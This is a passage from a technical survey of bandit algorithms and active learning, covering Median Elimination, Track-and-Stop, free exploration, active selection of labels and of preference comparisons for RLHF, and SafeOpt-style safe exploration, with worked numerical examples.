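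Sampling all K arms equally is reasonable when only the final recommendation matters, though it is wasteful when every patient counts. Bubeck and colleagues show that if the learner then recommends the arm with the highest average, the simple regret is at most Σ Δ_a exp(−Δ_a² T/K). For the two treatments and 1,000 patients, this bound is 0.0007. Simple regret does not count the 50 cures lost during the trial.

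### Median Elimination

Suppose the learner samples each of K arms equally often and wants to find one whose mean is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Any of the K averages could be badly wrong, so the usual proof limits each arm's failure probability to δ/K. Hoeffding's inequality then gives about (4/ε²) ln(2K/δ) samples per arm, a number that grows with the logarithm of K.

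Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2002), in *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to avoid that logarithm. In each round of their algorithm, Median Elimination, the learner samples every remaining arm equally often and drops the half with the lower average rewards.

In round i, the best remaining mean falls by more than ε_i with probability at most δ_i. These limits start at ε/4 and δ/2, and after each round the learner multiplies ε_i by 3/4 and δ_i by 1/2. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2006), the fuller version of the paper, sets the number of samples per arm at (4/ε_i²) ln(3/δ_i). For 16 arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rounds are as follows.

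| Round | Arms | ε_i | δ_i | Samples per arm | Samples in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 30,640 | 490,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.0188 | 0.0125 | 62,360 | 499,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0141 | 0.0063 | 124,880 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0031 | 246,930 | 494,000 |

A round fails only if it drops every arm within ε_i of the best one. This can happen if the best arm's average is too low by more than ε_i/2, which has probability at most δ_i/3. Otherwise, the round can fail only if at least half of the arms are worse than the best by more than ε_i and still match or beat its average. Each arm that much worse does so with probability at most δ_i/3, so the expected fraction of arms that do is at most δ_i/3. By Markov's inequality, the actual fraction reaches one half with probability at most 2δ_i/3. Because the argument bounds a fraction of the arms, it holds for any K and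 introduces no ln K term.

The allowances sum to ε and δ, since ε/4 × (1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + …) = ε and δ/2 + δ/4 + … = δ. Each round has half as many arms as the one before, and each arm needs 16/9 times as many samples, apart from the slowly growing logarithm of 1/δ_i. Each round therefore eventually takes close to 8/9 as many samples as the previous one. The sum of such a series is finite, so the total is of order (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) however many rounds there are. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved a matching lower bound in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*.

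However, the constants are very large. Median Elimination uses about 2 million samples for the 16 arms, while the even split needs about 41,000. With the same ε and δ, Median Elimination uses fewer samples than the even split only when there are more than 10^644 arms. The result describes how the number of samples grows with K, but it is not a good reason to choose the algorithm for a trial of ordinary size.

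Median Elimination also doesn't adapt to the gaps, so in the first round it samples a clearly inferior arm as many times as a good one. Successive Elimination, from the same 2006 paper, samples the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average falls two confidence radii below the highest average. With high probability, an arm with gap Δ_a then needs only about ln(K/(δΔ_a))/Δ_a² samples, so the algorithm drops clearly inferior arms early.

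### Why low regret hinders identification

The company could also run UCB1 during its tests and pick a formula at the end. If the learner recommends an arm at random, in proportion to how often it played each one, the simple regret equals the cumulative regret divided by T. UCB1 loses about 88 cures over 10,000 patients, so its simple regret under this scheme is about 0.009.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that there is a limit to how much better such a rule can do. Suppose a rule's cumulative regret is at most of order f(T) on every problem with rewards of 0 or 1. Take any three or more success rates, all different and none equal to 1. Then for some ordering of the arms,

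r_T ≥ (Δ/2) exp(−D f(T)),

where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant that does not depend on T. The slower the cumulative regret grows, the higher this floor. For a rule with logarithmic regret, the floor is (Δ/2) T^(−D), a power of T, while the simple regret of an even split falls exponentially. The theorem has to allow for reordering because a rule that always plays and recommends the first arm is right whenever that arm happens to be the best.

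A low-regret rule has this weakness because it rarely samples the runner-up. The example with two treatments shows the effect, although the theorem requires a third. At the Lai-Robbins rate, B gets 207 of 10,000 patients. If we treat that number as fixed, the chance that B's average ends up above A's is about 2 in 10,000 by the normal approximation. With a million patients, B gets only 311, and the chance is still about 5 in a million. Splitting 10,000 patients evenly makes the chance of this error negligible, because the less-sampled arm limits the precision of the comparison.

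The proof considers an extreme case in which the best arm has failed every time. A low-regret rule stops playing such an arm after on the order of ln T plays, and the probability of that many failures in a row falls only as a power of T. If the worst arm has also failed every time, the data do not distinguish the two. Swapping the two arms leaves the learner's recommendation unchanged, so it must miss the best arm at least half the time in one of the two orders.

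This floor matters only when T is large. Bubeck and colleagues simulated problems with 20 arms and found that UCB sampling beat the even split at moderate numbers of rounds, because it soon concentrated on the few arms that could still be the best. The even split must eventually do better, but by then the simple regret is usually too small for a computer to represent. A company with many formulas and few volunteers may therefore do better with a UCB rule, particularly one with a wide bonus, since widening the bonus lowers the bound on simple regret, though it raises the bound on cumulative regret.

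### The characteristic time

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, worked out how many samples a problem requires to identify the best arm with a given confidence. Like the Lai-Robbins proof, their argument compares the actual problem with alternative ones, but an alternative can now differ in every arm rather than just one.

Let τ be the number of samples at which the learner stops, and consider any rival world in which a different arm is best. A rule with error probability at most δ recommends A with probability at least 1 − δ in the actual world and at most δ in the rival. Its data must therefore be able to distinguish the two, which requires

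Σ_a E[n_a] KL(μ_a, λ_a) ≥ KL(δ, 1 − δ),

where λ_a is the mean of arm a in the rival world. On the right side, KL is the divergence between a coin with success rate δ and one with rate 1 − δ. The inequality must hold for the rival that is hardest to tell apart, and the learner can do no better than to choose the proportions w_a in which it samples the arms to make that rival as easy to detect as possible. This gives

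E[τ] ≥ T* × KL(δ, 1 − δ), with 1/T* = max over w of min over rivals λ of Σ_a w_a KL(μ_a, λ_a).

The characteristic time, T*, is the number of samples the learner needs to gain each unit of evidence against the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

In a simple example, arms A and B have normally distributed rewards with means of 0.9 and 0.8 and a variance σ² of 0.25. If the learner samples them equally, the alternative that is hardest to rule out has both means at about 0.85, with B just ahead. Each mean shifts by 0.05, and the divergence between the normal distributions is the squared shift divided by 2σ², or 0.005. Each sample therefore provides 0.005 units of evidence, and T* is the reciprocal, 200. In general, T* = 8σ²/Δ² for two such arms, where Δ is the gap between their means. For an error probability δ of 5%, KL(0.05, 0.95) is 2.65, so any rule needs at least 530 samples on average.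 Reducing δ to 1% raises this minimum to about 900, while halving the gap quadruples the minimum for a given δ.

An uneven allocation requires more samples. If only 10% of them go to B, the evidence per sample falls to 0.0018 and the requirement rises to about 1,470.

Some of the 530 samples are needed only because the learner doesn't know the gap. If it knew that the gap was 0.1, it could split 271 samples evenly between the arms and be wrong only 5% of the time. The same plan would be wrong more often if the gap were smaller, and the theorem covers only rules that are wrong at most 5% of the time whatever the gap.

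Results vary less when they are actual cures and failures, with cure rates of 0.9 and 0.8. The characteristic time is then about 100, the lower bound is 265 patients, and the best allocation gives A to 52% of them. For three arms with rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, Garivier and Kaufmann calculate ideal shares of 39%, 42% and 19%, so the second-best arm gets more samples than the best.

### Track-and-Stop

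The ideal shares depend on the unknown means, so Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop rule estimates the means during sampling. After each sample, the learner calculates the ideal shares for the current averages and plays the arm furthest below its target. If any arm has had fewer than about √t samples after t rounds, the learner plays the least-sampled arm instead. These forced samples are rarely useful, but without them the learner might never stop when the second and third arms are equally good.

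To decide when to stop, the learner compares the leading arm a with each other arm b. Let m be the average of all their results pooled together, and let x_a and x_b be their separate averages. The evidence that a is better than b is

Z = n_a KL(x_a, m) + n_b KL(x_b, m).

Z measures, on a log scale, how much better two different means explain the data than a single shared mean. The learner stops when Z exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) for every other arm b, and recommends arm a. For rewards of 0 or 1, this threshold keeps the error probability below δ, however the learner chooses its samples.

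As δ tends to zero, the average number of samples divided by ln(1/δ) tends to T*, so no rule can do better in that limit. At 5% error, the trial of two treatments still needs about four times the lower bound of 265 patients, because Z grows by about 1 for every 100 patients and reaches the threshold after roughly 1,070. Garivier and Kaufmann found that a smaller threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), still kept the error below δ in simulations, but they had no proof that it always does. It would stop the trial after about 500 patients.

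Recalculating the ideal shares after every sample is also slow when there are many arms. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) describes later rules that reduce this computation, including a 2019 method that takes one gradient step per round instead of solving the whole problem again.

The theory so far requires a single best arm. If two arms tie for best, no amount of data can show that one is better, and T* is infinite. Truong (2025), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima*, changed the stopping rule to allow for ties and proved that the new rule is asymptotically optimal, provided the learner knows in advance how many arms are tied for best.

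### When the budget is fixed

The same characteristic time does not generally govern the fixed-budget setting, though it does for two normal arms with known variances. In that case, the best plan is to sample each arm in proportion to its standard deviation, without adjusting to the results. Qin (2023), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the fixed-budget setting has any equivalent of T*, meaning a measure of each problem's difficulty that one rule attains on all problems.

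*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (July 2026) proved that, with a fixed budget and three or more arms, no single rule is best on every problem, for a broad class of reward distributions that includes successes and failures. A designer therefore has to choose which problems a rule should handle best. Successive Rejects, a good rule described in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), divides the budget into K − 1 phases and drops one arm after each. Its simple regret is of order exp(−cT/(H ln K)), where H is the sum of 1/Δ_a² over the inferior arms and c is a constant. This is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

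### A free exploration budget

Many real projects have a test phase followed by a long period of use in which errors count. For example, engineers can try several robot controllers in a laboratory, then keep learning once the robot is at work. Hou, Zhong and Tan (2026), in *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits*, model this by making the first F of T rounds free, so that regret counts only from round F + 1. With F = 0 this is the ordinary bandit problem, and with F = T − 1 it is the problem of minimising simple regret.

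They proved that, even with a free phase, a consistent rule must play each inferior arm as often as the Lai-Robbins theorem requires, which is of order ln T over both phases together. The learner can make some of those plays in the free phase without adding regret, so how much the phase helps depends on the size of F relative to ln T.

- If F stays constant as T grows, the saving is negligible in the long run.
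- If F grows faster than ln T, the learner can identify the best arm in the free phase and then play it throughout, with an expected regret that tends to zero.
- If F grows in proportion to ln T, the free phase saves part of the regret, and how the learner uses it matters.

With the two treatments and 10,000 patients, a doctor who knew that B was worse could give it to 207 free patients and avoid almost all of the Lai-Robbins regret of 21. A doctor who doesn't know which treatment is worse must use some of the free patients to find out.

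Keeping regret low can take more evidence than identifying the best arm. In ordinary best-arm identification, a learner stops sampling an arm once it is confident that the arm is inferior. A 5% risk of error may be acceptable for a report, but a doctor who then commits to one treatment for 10,000 patients could lose 50 cures on average. Low regret requires an error probability of about 1/T, so the doctor needs more evidence on treatment B even after it looks worse, and it is better to collect that evidence while sampling B adds no regret.

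Hou and colleagues propose a rule for the free phase that samples all arms equally until some are clearly inferior, then gives the inferior arms extra samples until each has about the number that the Lai-Robbins formula requires. After the free phase, the learner switches to KL-UCB, which also uses the results already collected.

Hou and colleagues also require the saving to be reliable, because a learner who picks one of two arms at random and spends the whole free phase on it saves half the possible regret on average, but saves nothing half the time. They study rules that save a given fraction of what an informed learner could, with a probability that tends to 1 at a set rate. When all good arms share one mean and all bad arms share another, the saving changes sharply at certain budgets. No rule can be this reliable below a certain budget. Above it, the learner needs some free rounds to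 tell the groups apart, and each further round spent on a bad arm saves that arm's full gap. Almost no regret remains once the budget slightly exceeds the total number of rounds needed for the bad arms. Their rule comes close to the lower bound in this two-mean setting.

In simulations with ten arms, free exploration helped even when the learner ran KL-UCB from the start. Sampling all arms equally in the free phase helped more, and the new rule helped most. When four inferior arms were close to the best one and five were far below it, equal sampling no longer beat KL-UCB, but the new rule still did.

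All these results assume that rewards have the same distribution in both phases. The free samples become less useful as the two distributions diverge. For example, a controller that works well on a laboratory floor may slip on a wet one.

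## Choosing which data to collect, 2004 to 2026

In active learning, the learner chooses which data to collect or which labels to request. Searching for the best arm is one example, but a learner may instead need accurate estimates for every arm, a classifier that makes few mistakes, or a model of what people prefer. To use bandit methods, one must first define the arms and the reward or loss. The choice is not obvious, because collecting data produces no reward in itself.

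### Estimating every mean equally well

Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider a company that polls customers online about several products, which are the arms. Customers agree about some products and disagree about others, and the company wants a good estimate of the average opinion of each. The loss is the largest expected squared error among the estimated means, measured once at the end.

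If the company fixes in advance that product k gets T_k of the n answers, the expected squared error of its average is σ_k²/T_k, where σ_k² is the variance of a single answer. At the best allocation all these errors are equal. Otherwise the company could reduce the largest error by taking samples from a product with a smaller one. If the common error is c, then T_k = σ_k²/c, and because the T_k add up to n,

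T_k = n σ_k² / Σ_j σ_j².

To minimize the largest expected squared error among several estimated means, the number of samples from each source should be proportional to its variance. Suppose half of all customers like one product and about 95% like another, giving variances of about 0.25 and 0.05. With 300 samples, the best allocation is 250 for the first product and 50 for the second, which makes both errors about 0.001. An equal split gives a largest error of 0.25/150, or about 0.00167, and would need 500 samples to reduce it to 0.001.

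This aim conflicts with low regret. For the treatments that cure 90% and 80% of patients, the variances are 0.09 and 0.16. A doctor who wants equally good estimates of both rates should therefore give the worse treatment to 64% of patients. In a trial of 10,000 patients, this loses 640 cures, while an even split loses 500.

The company does not know the variances beforehand. If it simply used its current estimates, a few early customers who happened to agree could make a divisive product look settled, and the company would stop asking about it. An earlier rule by András Antos, Vikram Grover and Csaba Szepesvári avoids this by forcing at least √n samples of every arm. Carpentier and colleagues use optimism instead, applied to the variance. Their rule CH-AS, for answers between 0 and 1, samples the arm with the highest value of

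( v_k + 3√( ln(1/δ) / (2T_k) ) ) / T_k,

where v_k is the arm's estimated variance, T_k is now its number of samples so far, and δ is n^(−5/2). The numerator is an upper confidence bound on the variance, so the whole expression is the largest error that the arm's average might plausibly have.

They measure a rule by its excess error, the amount by which its largest error exceeds that of the ideal allocation. For CH-AS the leading term of their bound is of order

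√(ln n) / ( n^(3/2) λ^(5/2) ),

where λ is the smallest share in the ideal allocation, 1/6 in the example. The ideal error falls only as 1/n, so the excess eventually becomes negligible beside it. At 300 samples, however, the bound is above 1, which is no limit at all for answers between 0 and 1. The bonus is also too wide to be useful at that point. After 150 samples it is 0.65, more than either variance, and without noise the rule would split the 300 samples about 163 to 137.

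Another rule, B-AS, uses a tighter bound whose width depends on the arm's own standard deviation. It keeps every arm's number of samples within order √n of the ideal, up to logarithmic factors, however small λ is. Even so, the bound on excess error still contains a factor of 1/λ. Carpentier and colleagues could remove this factor only for normally distributed samples.

The reason is that a rule can distort its own estimates by reacting to its data. Suppose an arm pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true mean is 0. If the first few results are all +1, the estimated mean is badly wrong but the estimated variance is zero, so the rule tends to stop sampling the arm. If the results are evenly divided, the estimated mean is exactly right but the estimated variance is as high as possible, so the rule takes more samples. For a normal distribution, the average and the estimated variance of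 a fixed number of samples are independent, and the problem disappears. In simulations with 1,000 samples, Carpentier and colleagues paired a normal arm of growing variance with a second arm of variance 1. The excess error of B-AS stayed level when the second arm was also normal, and rose when it paid +1 or −1. They had no lower bound to show whether this problem is unavoidable for every rule.

The choice of loss also affects how precisely the learner has to match the ideal allocation. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (2025) analyses similar rules for a family of losses and finds that departing from the ideal allocation does the most harm when the loss is the largest error. In the example, moving ten samples from the first product to the second raises the largest error by 4%. If the company minimised the sum of the two errors instead, the best allocation would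 be about 207 samples for the first product and 93 for the second, and the same move would raise the sum by only 0.5%.

### Query strategies as arms

A classifier sorts examples into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. Unlabelled emails are plentiful, but somebody has to read each one to label it. In the usual version of active learning, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled examples and can request a limited number of labels. After each label, it retrains the classifier and chooses the next example to label.

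A popular strategy is uncertainty sampling, which requests the label of the example for which the current classifier makes its least confident prediction. It works well if the classifier's boundary between the classes is nearly right. If the classifier is still poor, the learner uses up its labels refining the wrong boundary. Other strategies select examples that are typical of the pool. Since no strategy is best on every data set, one can treat the choice among them as a bandit problem.

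Baram, El Yaniv and Luz (2004), in *Online Choice of Active Learning Algorithms*, took this approach with three strategies. Strictly speaking, the arms in their algorithm are the unlabelled examples, and the strategies' recommendations are weighted by past success. They had to define a reward, because a label such as "spam" is not a payoff. The natural reward would be the classifier's accuracy on new examples, but measuring that takes more labels than the learner can get. They instead used the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the unlabelled pool, which is highest when the predictions are evenly divided between the classes. The combination did almost as well as the best of the three strategies, and sometimes better. The entropy is a crude measure of accuracy, though. A classifier that correctly marks 10% of emails as spam scores 0.33, while one that wrongly marks half of them scores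 0.69.

### Importance weighting

Accuracy on the labels already collected is also a poor reward, because the learner did not choose them at random. Suppose a classifier gets 60% of the 100 hard emails in a pool right and 98% of the 900 easy ones. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 94.2%, but if half of the labelled emails are hard, its accuracy on the labelled set is only about 79%.

Importance weighting corrects for this. The learner chooses examples at random with known probabilities and gives each label a weight inversely proportional to the probability of choosing it. If q_i is the probability of choosing example i from a pool of N, and c_i is 1 when the classifier is right about it and 0 otherwise, the estimate from one draw is c_i/(N q_i). Its average over the draw is

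Σ_i q_i × c_i / (N q_i) = (1/N) Σ_i c_i,

which is the accuracy on the whole pool. In the example, a hard email has a weight of 0.2 and an easy one a weight of 1.8, and the weighted average comes out at 94.2%.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) developed the method for examples that arrive one at a time. The learner asks for each new example's label with some probability p, and if it gets the label, it counts the example 1/p times in training. According to slides titled *active learning*, this procedure is consistent however p is chosen, as long as it is above zero, so with enough data the selection does not bias the final classifier.

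The slides also give a rule for p that resembles a bandit calculation. When example t arrives, the learner finds the classifier with the lowest estimated error rate, and then the best one that puts this example in the other class. Let Δ be the difference between their error rates. If Δ is below about √(ln t / t), there is not yet enough data to tell the two apart, and the learner asks for the label. Otherwise it asks with a probability of order ln t / (Δ² t). For the 10,000th example and a Δ of 0.1, that is about 9%, ignoring constants. Hsu and Langford, in *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, describe the principle as labelling an example with a probability proportional to its usefulness.

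The drawback of importance weighting is its variance. If a learner has a 1% chance of requesting an example's label, it has to count that example 100 times when it does get the label, so one unusual email can change the classifier greatly.

### Hsu and Lin's experiments

*Active Learning by Learning* (Hsu and Lin, 2015) treats active-learning strategies as the arms and uses importance-weighted accuracy as the reward. The four arms are uncertainty sampling, two strategies that also look for typical examples, and random choice. In each round, the learner draws a strategy, asks for the label of an example that the strategy suggests, retrains the classifier and computes its weighted accuracy. It then credits every strategy that suggested the same example. Random choice can pick any example, including one that already has a label, so every example has a nonzero probability of being picked, as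 the weighting requires.

UCB1 would be a poor choice for these arms because it assumes that each arm's rewards keep the same distribution. Accuracy tends to rise as labels accumulate, whichever strategy the learner uses, and a strategy that helps early may be useless later. Hsu and Lin therefore used a rule for rewards that can change arbitrarily. On a breast cancer data set, one strategy alone did worse at first than an equal mixture of two, but better by the end.

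They tested the method on six small data sets, starting with one labelled example from each class. As the labelled share of the pool grew from 5% to 50%, they compared the method's accuracy at seven points with that of each strategy used alone. The table ranks the strategies by accuracy on each data set at each point.

| Strategy used alone | Combination better | No significant difference | Combination worse |
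|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 37 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 35 | 1 |
| Third | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Worst | 25 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 121 | 3 |

The bandit rule mostly protects the learner from a bad strategy and rarely beats the best one. With only ten runs per data set, the many ties may hide real differences. On most of the data sets, the method did better than one that used Baram and colleagues' entropy reward. On the heart disease data, the entropy was a poor guide to the classifier's true accuracy.

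Hsu and Lin's proof that the reward is unbiased applies only to a classifier fixed before the learner draws the labels, but the algorithm scores a classifier trained on those same labels. Weighting corrects for how the examples were selected, but not for overfitting to them.

### Classifiers as arms

*Building Bridges* (Ganti and Gray, 2013) treats the possible classifiers as arms, for example all linear ones up to a certain size. The loss of an arm is its expected error on new examples, so there is no need to invent a reward. The learner never observes this loss directly, but each label improves the estimate for many classifiers at once, much as one visit to the website provides information about many layouts.

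The LCB-AL algorithm repeats two steps. It first picks the classifier with the smallest lower confidence bound on its loss, which is optimism applied to losses instead of rewards. It then picks an example whose label will make its estimate of that loss more precise. With importance weights, the variance of the estimate depends on Σ L_i²/q_i, where L_i is the classifier's loss on example i and q_i is the probability of picking that example. The sum is smallest when q_i is proportional to L_i. For an example without a label, the algorithm calculates L_i as if the classifier's prediction were right, so the loss is largest near the boundary between the classes. The algorithm is therefore most likely to pick unlabelled examples near the boundary and labelled examples that the classifier gets wrong. An extra term in the first step discourages extreme classifiers, which limits the harm from large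 weights.

Ganti and Gray compared it on four data sets with passive learning, in which the learner does not choose the examples, and with two other active methods, UPAL and BMAL. UPAL uses importance weights without confidence bounds, and BMAL picks a batch of examples at once to represent the pool. The table gives error rates after 300 labels.

| Data set | LCB-AL | UPAL | BMAL | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
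| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.1% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Abalone | 26.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 27.7% |
| Statlog | 3.5% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| White wine | 27.7% | 26.8% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

On the wine data, passive learning beat all three active methods. LCB-AL's results varied less between runs than UPAL's on every data set, which is consistent with the confidence bounds and the extra term controlling the variance. Ganti and Gray proved that their lower confidence bounds hold for a finite set of classifiers, but they did not prove that the algorithm's error approaches the best possible.

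### Duelling bandits

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a score. Developers of language models use such comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted scores. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a response with score r beats one with score r′ with probability

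1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r′))).

A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

In a duelling bandit problem, the learner chooses two arms in each round and sees only which one wins. For language models, the arms are the possible responses to a prompt. One standard rule, double Thompson sampling, draws two sets of scores for the responses from the learner's current beliefs and compares the top response from each set. This rule keeps the learner's choices good, but once the learner is fairly sure which responses are best, it mostly compares those with one another. A developer collecting training data does not need the compared responses to be good, so a pair that includes a bad response may be a better choice.

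*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many methods for choosing comparisons rely on optimal experimental design. Two common criteria are D-optimality, which shrinks the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, and G-optimality, which shrinks the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both consider only an interval's width, not its position. For example, the estimated difference in score might be 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair of responses and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the learner already knows which response people prefer. It doesn't yet know this for the second pair, whose interval includes zero.

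Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

width − |estimated difference|,

where the width is the half-width of the interval. This is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. To see how much the rule can save, they take d pairs that provide no information about one another, with a true difference of 1 for all but one pair and a small difference ε for the last. Settling a pair takes on the order of one label divided by the square of its difference. A rule that equalises the widths labels every pair about as often as the hardest one and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops asking about the easy pairs and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

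Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee for every set of pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, it predicts the preferred response correctly for all of them. Each pair has a feature vector z, and its true difference is z·θ* for an unknown vector θ*. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to

ρ* = min over w of max over z of zᵀH⁻¹z / (z·θ*)²,

where w gives the share of labels for each pair and H is the information that an average label provides under those shares. The fraction compares a pair's squared uncertainty with its squared difference, so ρ* describes the pair that is hardest to settle under the best possible shares. Their lower bound has the same form as the characteristic time for finding the best arm, except that the rivals are now worlds in which at least one preference is reversed. If no true difference exceeds 2, ρ* is at most 1.2 times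 the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. If differences can reach 5, the factor is about 19. The full upper bound also contains logarithms, an unspecified constant and the cost of a warm-up phase.

The algorithm is active because it uses earlier answers to choose pairs, but its confidence intervals are valid only if those answers did not influence the choice. It therefore keeps a list of the pairs chosen in its main phase, then collects a fresh label for each entry and fits the final model to the new labels alone. This doubles the number of labels for that phase. The practical version that Zhao and Jun tested on synthetic data skips the relabeling and uses all the labels collected so far.

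They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's data set of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses, using it to choose which of the existing labels to reveal. They trained only the last, linear layer of a reward model and averaged the results over 50 runs. Reward models trained on the labels it chose predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on labels chosen at random or by four other methods. They also did better on average at picking the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, but some of the confidence intervals included zero improvement.

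### Selecting comparisons for language models

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with nine billion parameters on comparisons that their algorithm selected. For each prompt, the model generates 16 responses. A reward model with 100 slightly different output networks predicts the winner of every pair, and the algorithm selects the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

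The variance measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how close the contest is. If all 100 networks give a response a 50% chance of winning, the answer is unpredictable, but the variance is zero because their predictions are identical. If half of them give it 10% and half give it 90%, the answer will help show which half is wrong. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the algorithm chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral." The pair it ranked lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

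The value of a comparison changes as the reward model learns, because networks that once made different predictions about a pair may later make similar ones. Asghari and colleagues therefore update both models after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their algorithm matched a conventional method trained on 200,000. They project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion under the conventional method, but this is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

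Part of the tenfold saving comes from updating both models continually. The conventional method instead collects all its comparisons from the original language model before training. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updates continually but picks two of the 16 responses at random. It did much better than the conventional method, though not as well as the full algorithm. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the human choices and also judged the final responses. Real people may be less consistent, and the algorithm has no theoretical guarantee.

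*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of selecting pairs of responses to label. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models supply responses, and a large language model judges them in place of people. The comparison covered random choice, three rules from the duelling-bandit literature, including double Thompson sampling, and two new rules that look for a large difference in quality. One of the new rules, like double Thompson sampling, draws two guesses of all the scores, but it pairs the best response under one guess with the worst under the other. The new rules gave better results than the duelling-bandit rules, both for reward models and for language models trained on the data. Data collected by the system matched or beat data sets built by fixed recipes, with as little as one sixth of the labels.

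This seems to contradict Zhao and Jun, who concentrate on nearly tied pairs, but the aims differ. Near-ties matter for a reward model that has to order every pair correctly, while a language model may learn more from a clear contrast between a good and a bad response. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

The learner can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that select the comparison and the annotator together, because an expert's answer to a technical question can be more useful than a layperson's. According to the review, many selection rules rely on local approximations of the reward model, and nobody has fully studied how good these are for deep networks.

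Active selection does not always beat random sampling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons of its own responses without a separate reward model. The method selects prompts on which the model is uncertain, then filters response pairs by their difference in predicted reward. With equal budgets, random selection was hard to beat. A strong model may already produce varied and relevant responses, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve. Budget size also matters. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found clear gains from adaptive selection when human labels were scarce, because random sampling then used much of a small budget on redundant comparisons.

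## Expanding outward from options known to be safe, 2015 to 2026

Every rule described so far can try any option, and a bad choice loses one round's reward or wastes one label. Some mistakes are more serious, since electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord can cause pain and a badly tuned controller can crash a drone. In such cases the learner has to find a good option without trying any whose value is below a fixed safety threshold.

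Optimism is dangerous under this constraint, because an upper confidence bound tends to be high where the learner knows least. In the earlier Gaussian process example, a drug has a measured effect of 1 at a dose of 0.5, and GP-UCB next tries a dose of about 0.75. Suppose a negative effect means harm to the patient. At two standard deviations, the plausible effects run from −1.38 to 2.22 for the 0.75 dose and from 0.31 to 1.51 for the 0.5 dose. GP-UCB compares only the upper bounds, so it chooses 0.75 even though that dose could plausibly harm the patient.

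In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses lower bounds to determine which options it may measure and upper bounds to determine which of those are worth measuring.

### How SafeOpt works

SafeOpt starts from a safe seed, a set of options known to be safe before learning starts. Expanding beyond the seed requires similar options to have similar values, so SafeOpt makes two assumptions about the unknown function f. The first is that f has a bounded norm in the kernel's function space, which makes the Gaussian process's confidence intervals valid. The second is that f has a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the values of two options a distance d apart differ by at most L × d.

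For a finite set of options and a safety threshold h, each round has four steps.

- The learner computes a confidence interval for every option x and intersects it with the intervals from earlier rounds, so the lower bound ℓ(x) never falls and the upper bound u(x) never rises.
- It certifies an option x′ as safe if some x in the current safe set satisfies ℓ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h.
- Within the enlarged safe set, it lists the possible maximisers and the possible expanders. A possible maximiser has an upper bound at least as high as the best lower bound in the set. A possible expander satisfies u(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set, so a good enough result there could certify something new.
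- It measures whichever option on either list has the widest interval.

Suppose three patients have received the seed dose of 0.5, with an average effect of 1, and the lower bound on the effect at that dose is 0.6. With a slope limit of 2, the effect can't fall below the safety threshold of zero within 0.3 of the seed dose, so every dose from 0.2 to 0.8 is safe. After only one patient, the same calculation would give a safe range of about 0.35 to 0.65, which excludes GP-UCB's choice of 0.75.

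The untried dose of 0.8 has an interval from −1.6 to 2.2, but the results at 0.5 and the slope limit together rule out a negative effect. The dose is a possible maximiser because 2.2 exceeds 0.6, and a possible expander because an effect of 2.2 would certify doses up to 1.1 away. Among the safe doses, 0.2 and 0.8 have the widest intervals, so SafeOpt measures one of them next. If the results at 0.8 raise its lower bound to 0.3, the safe set grows to include 0.95.

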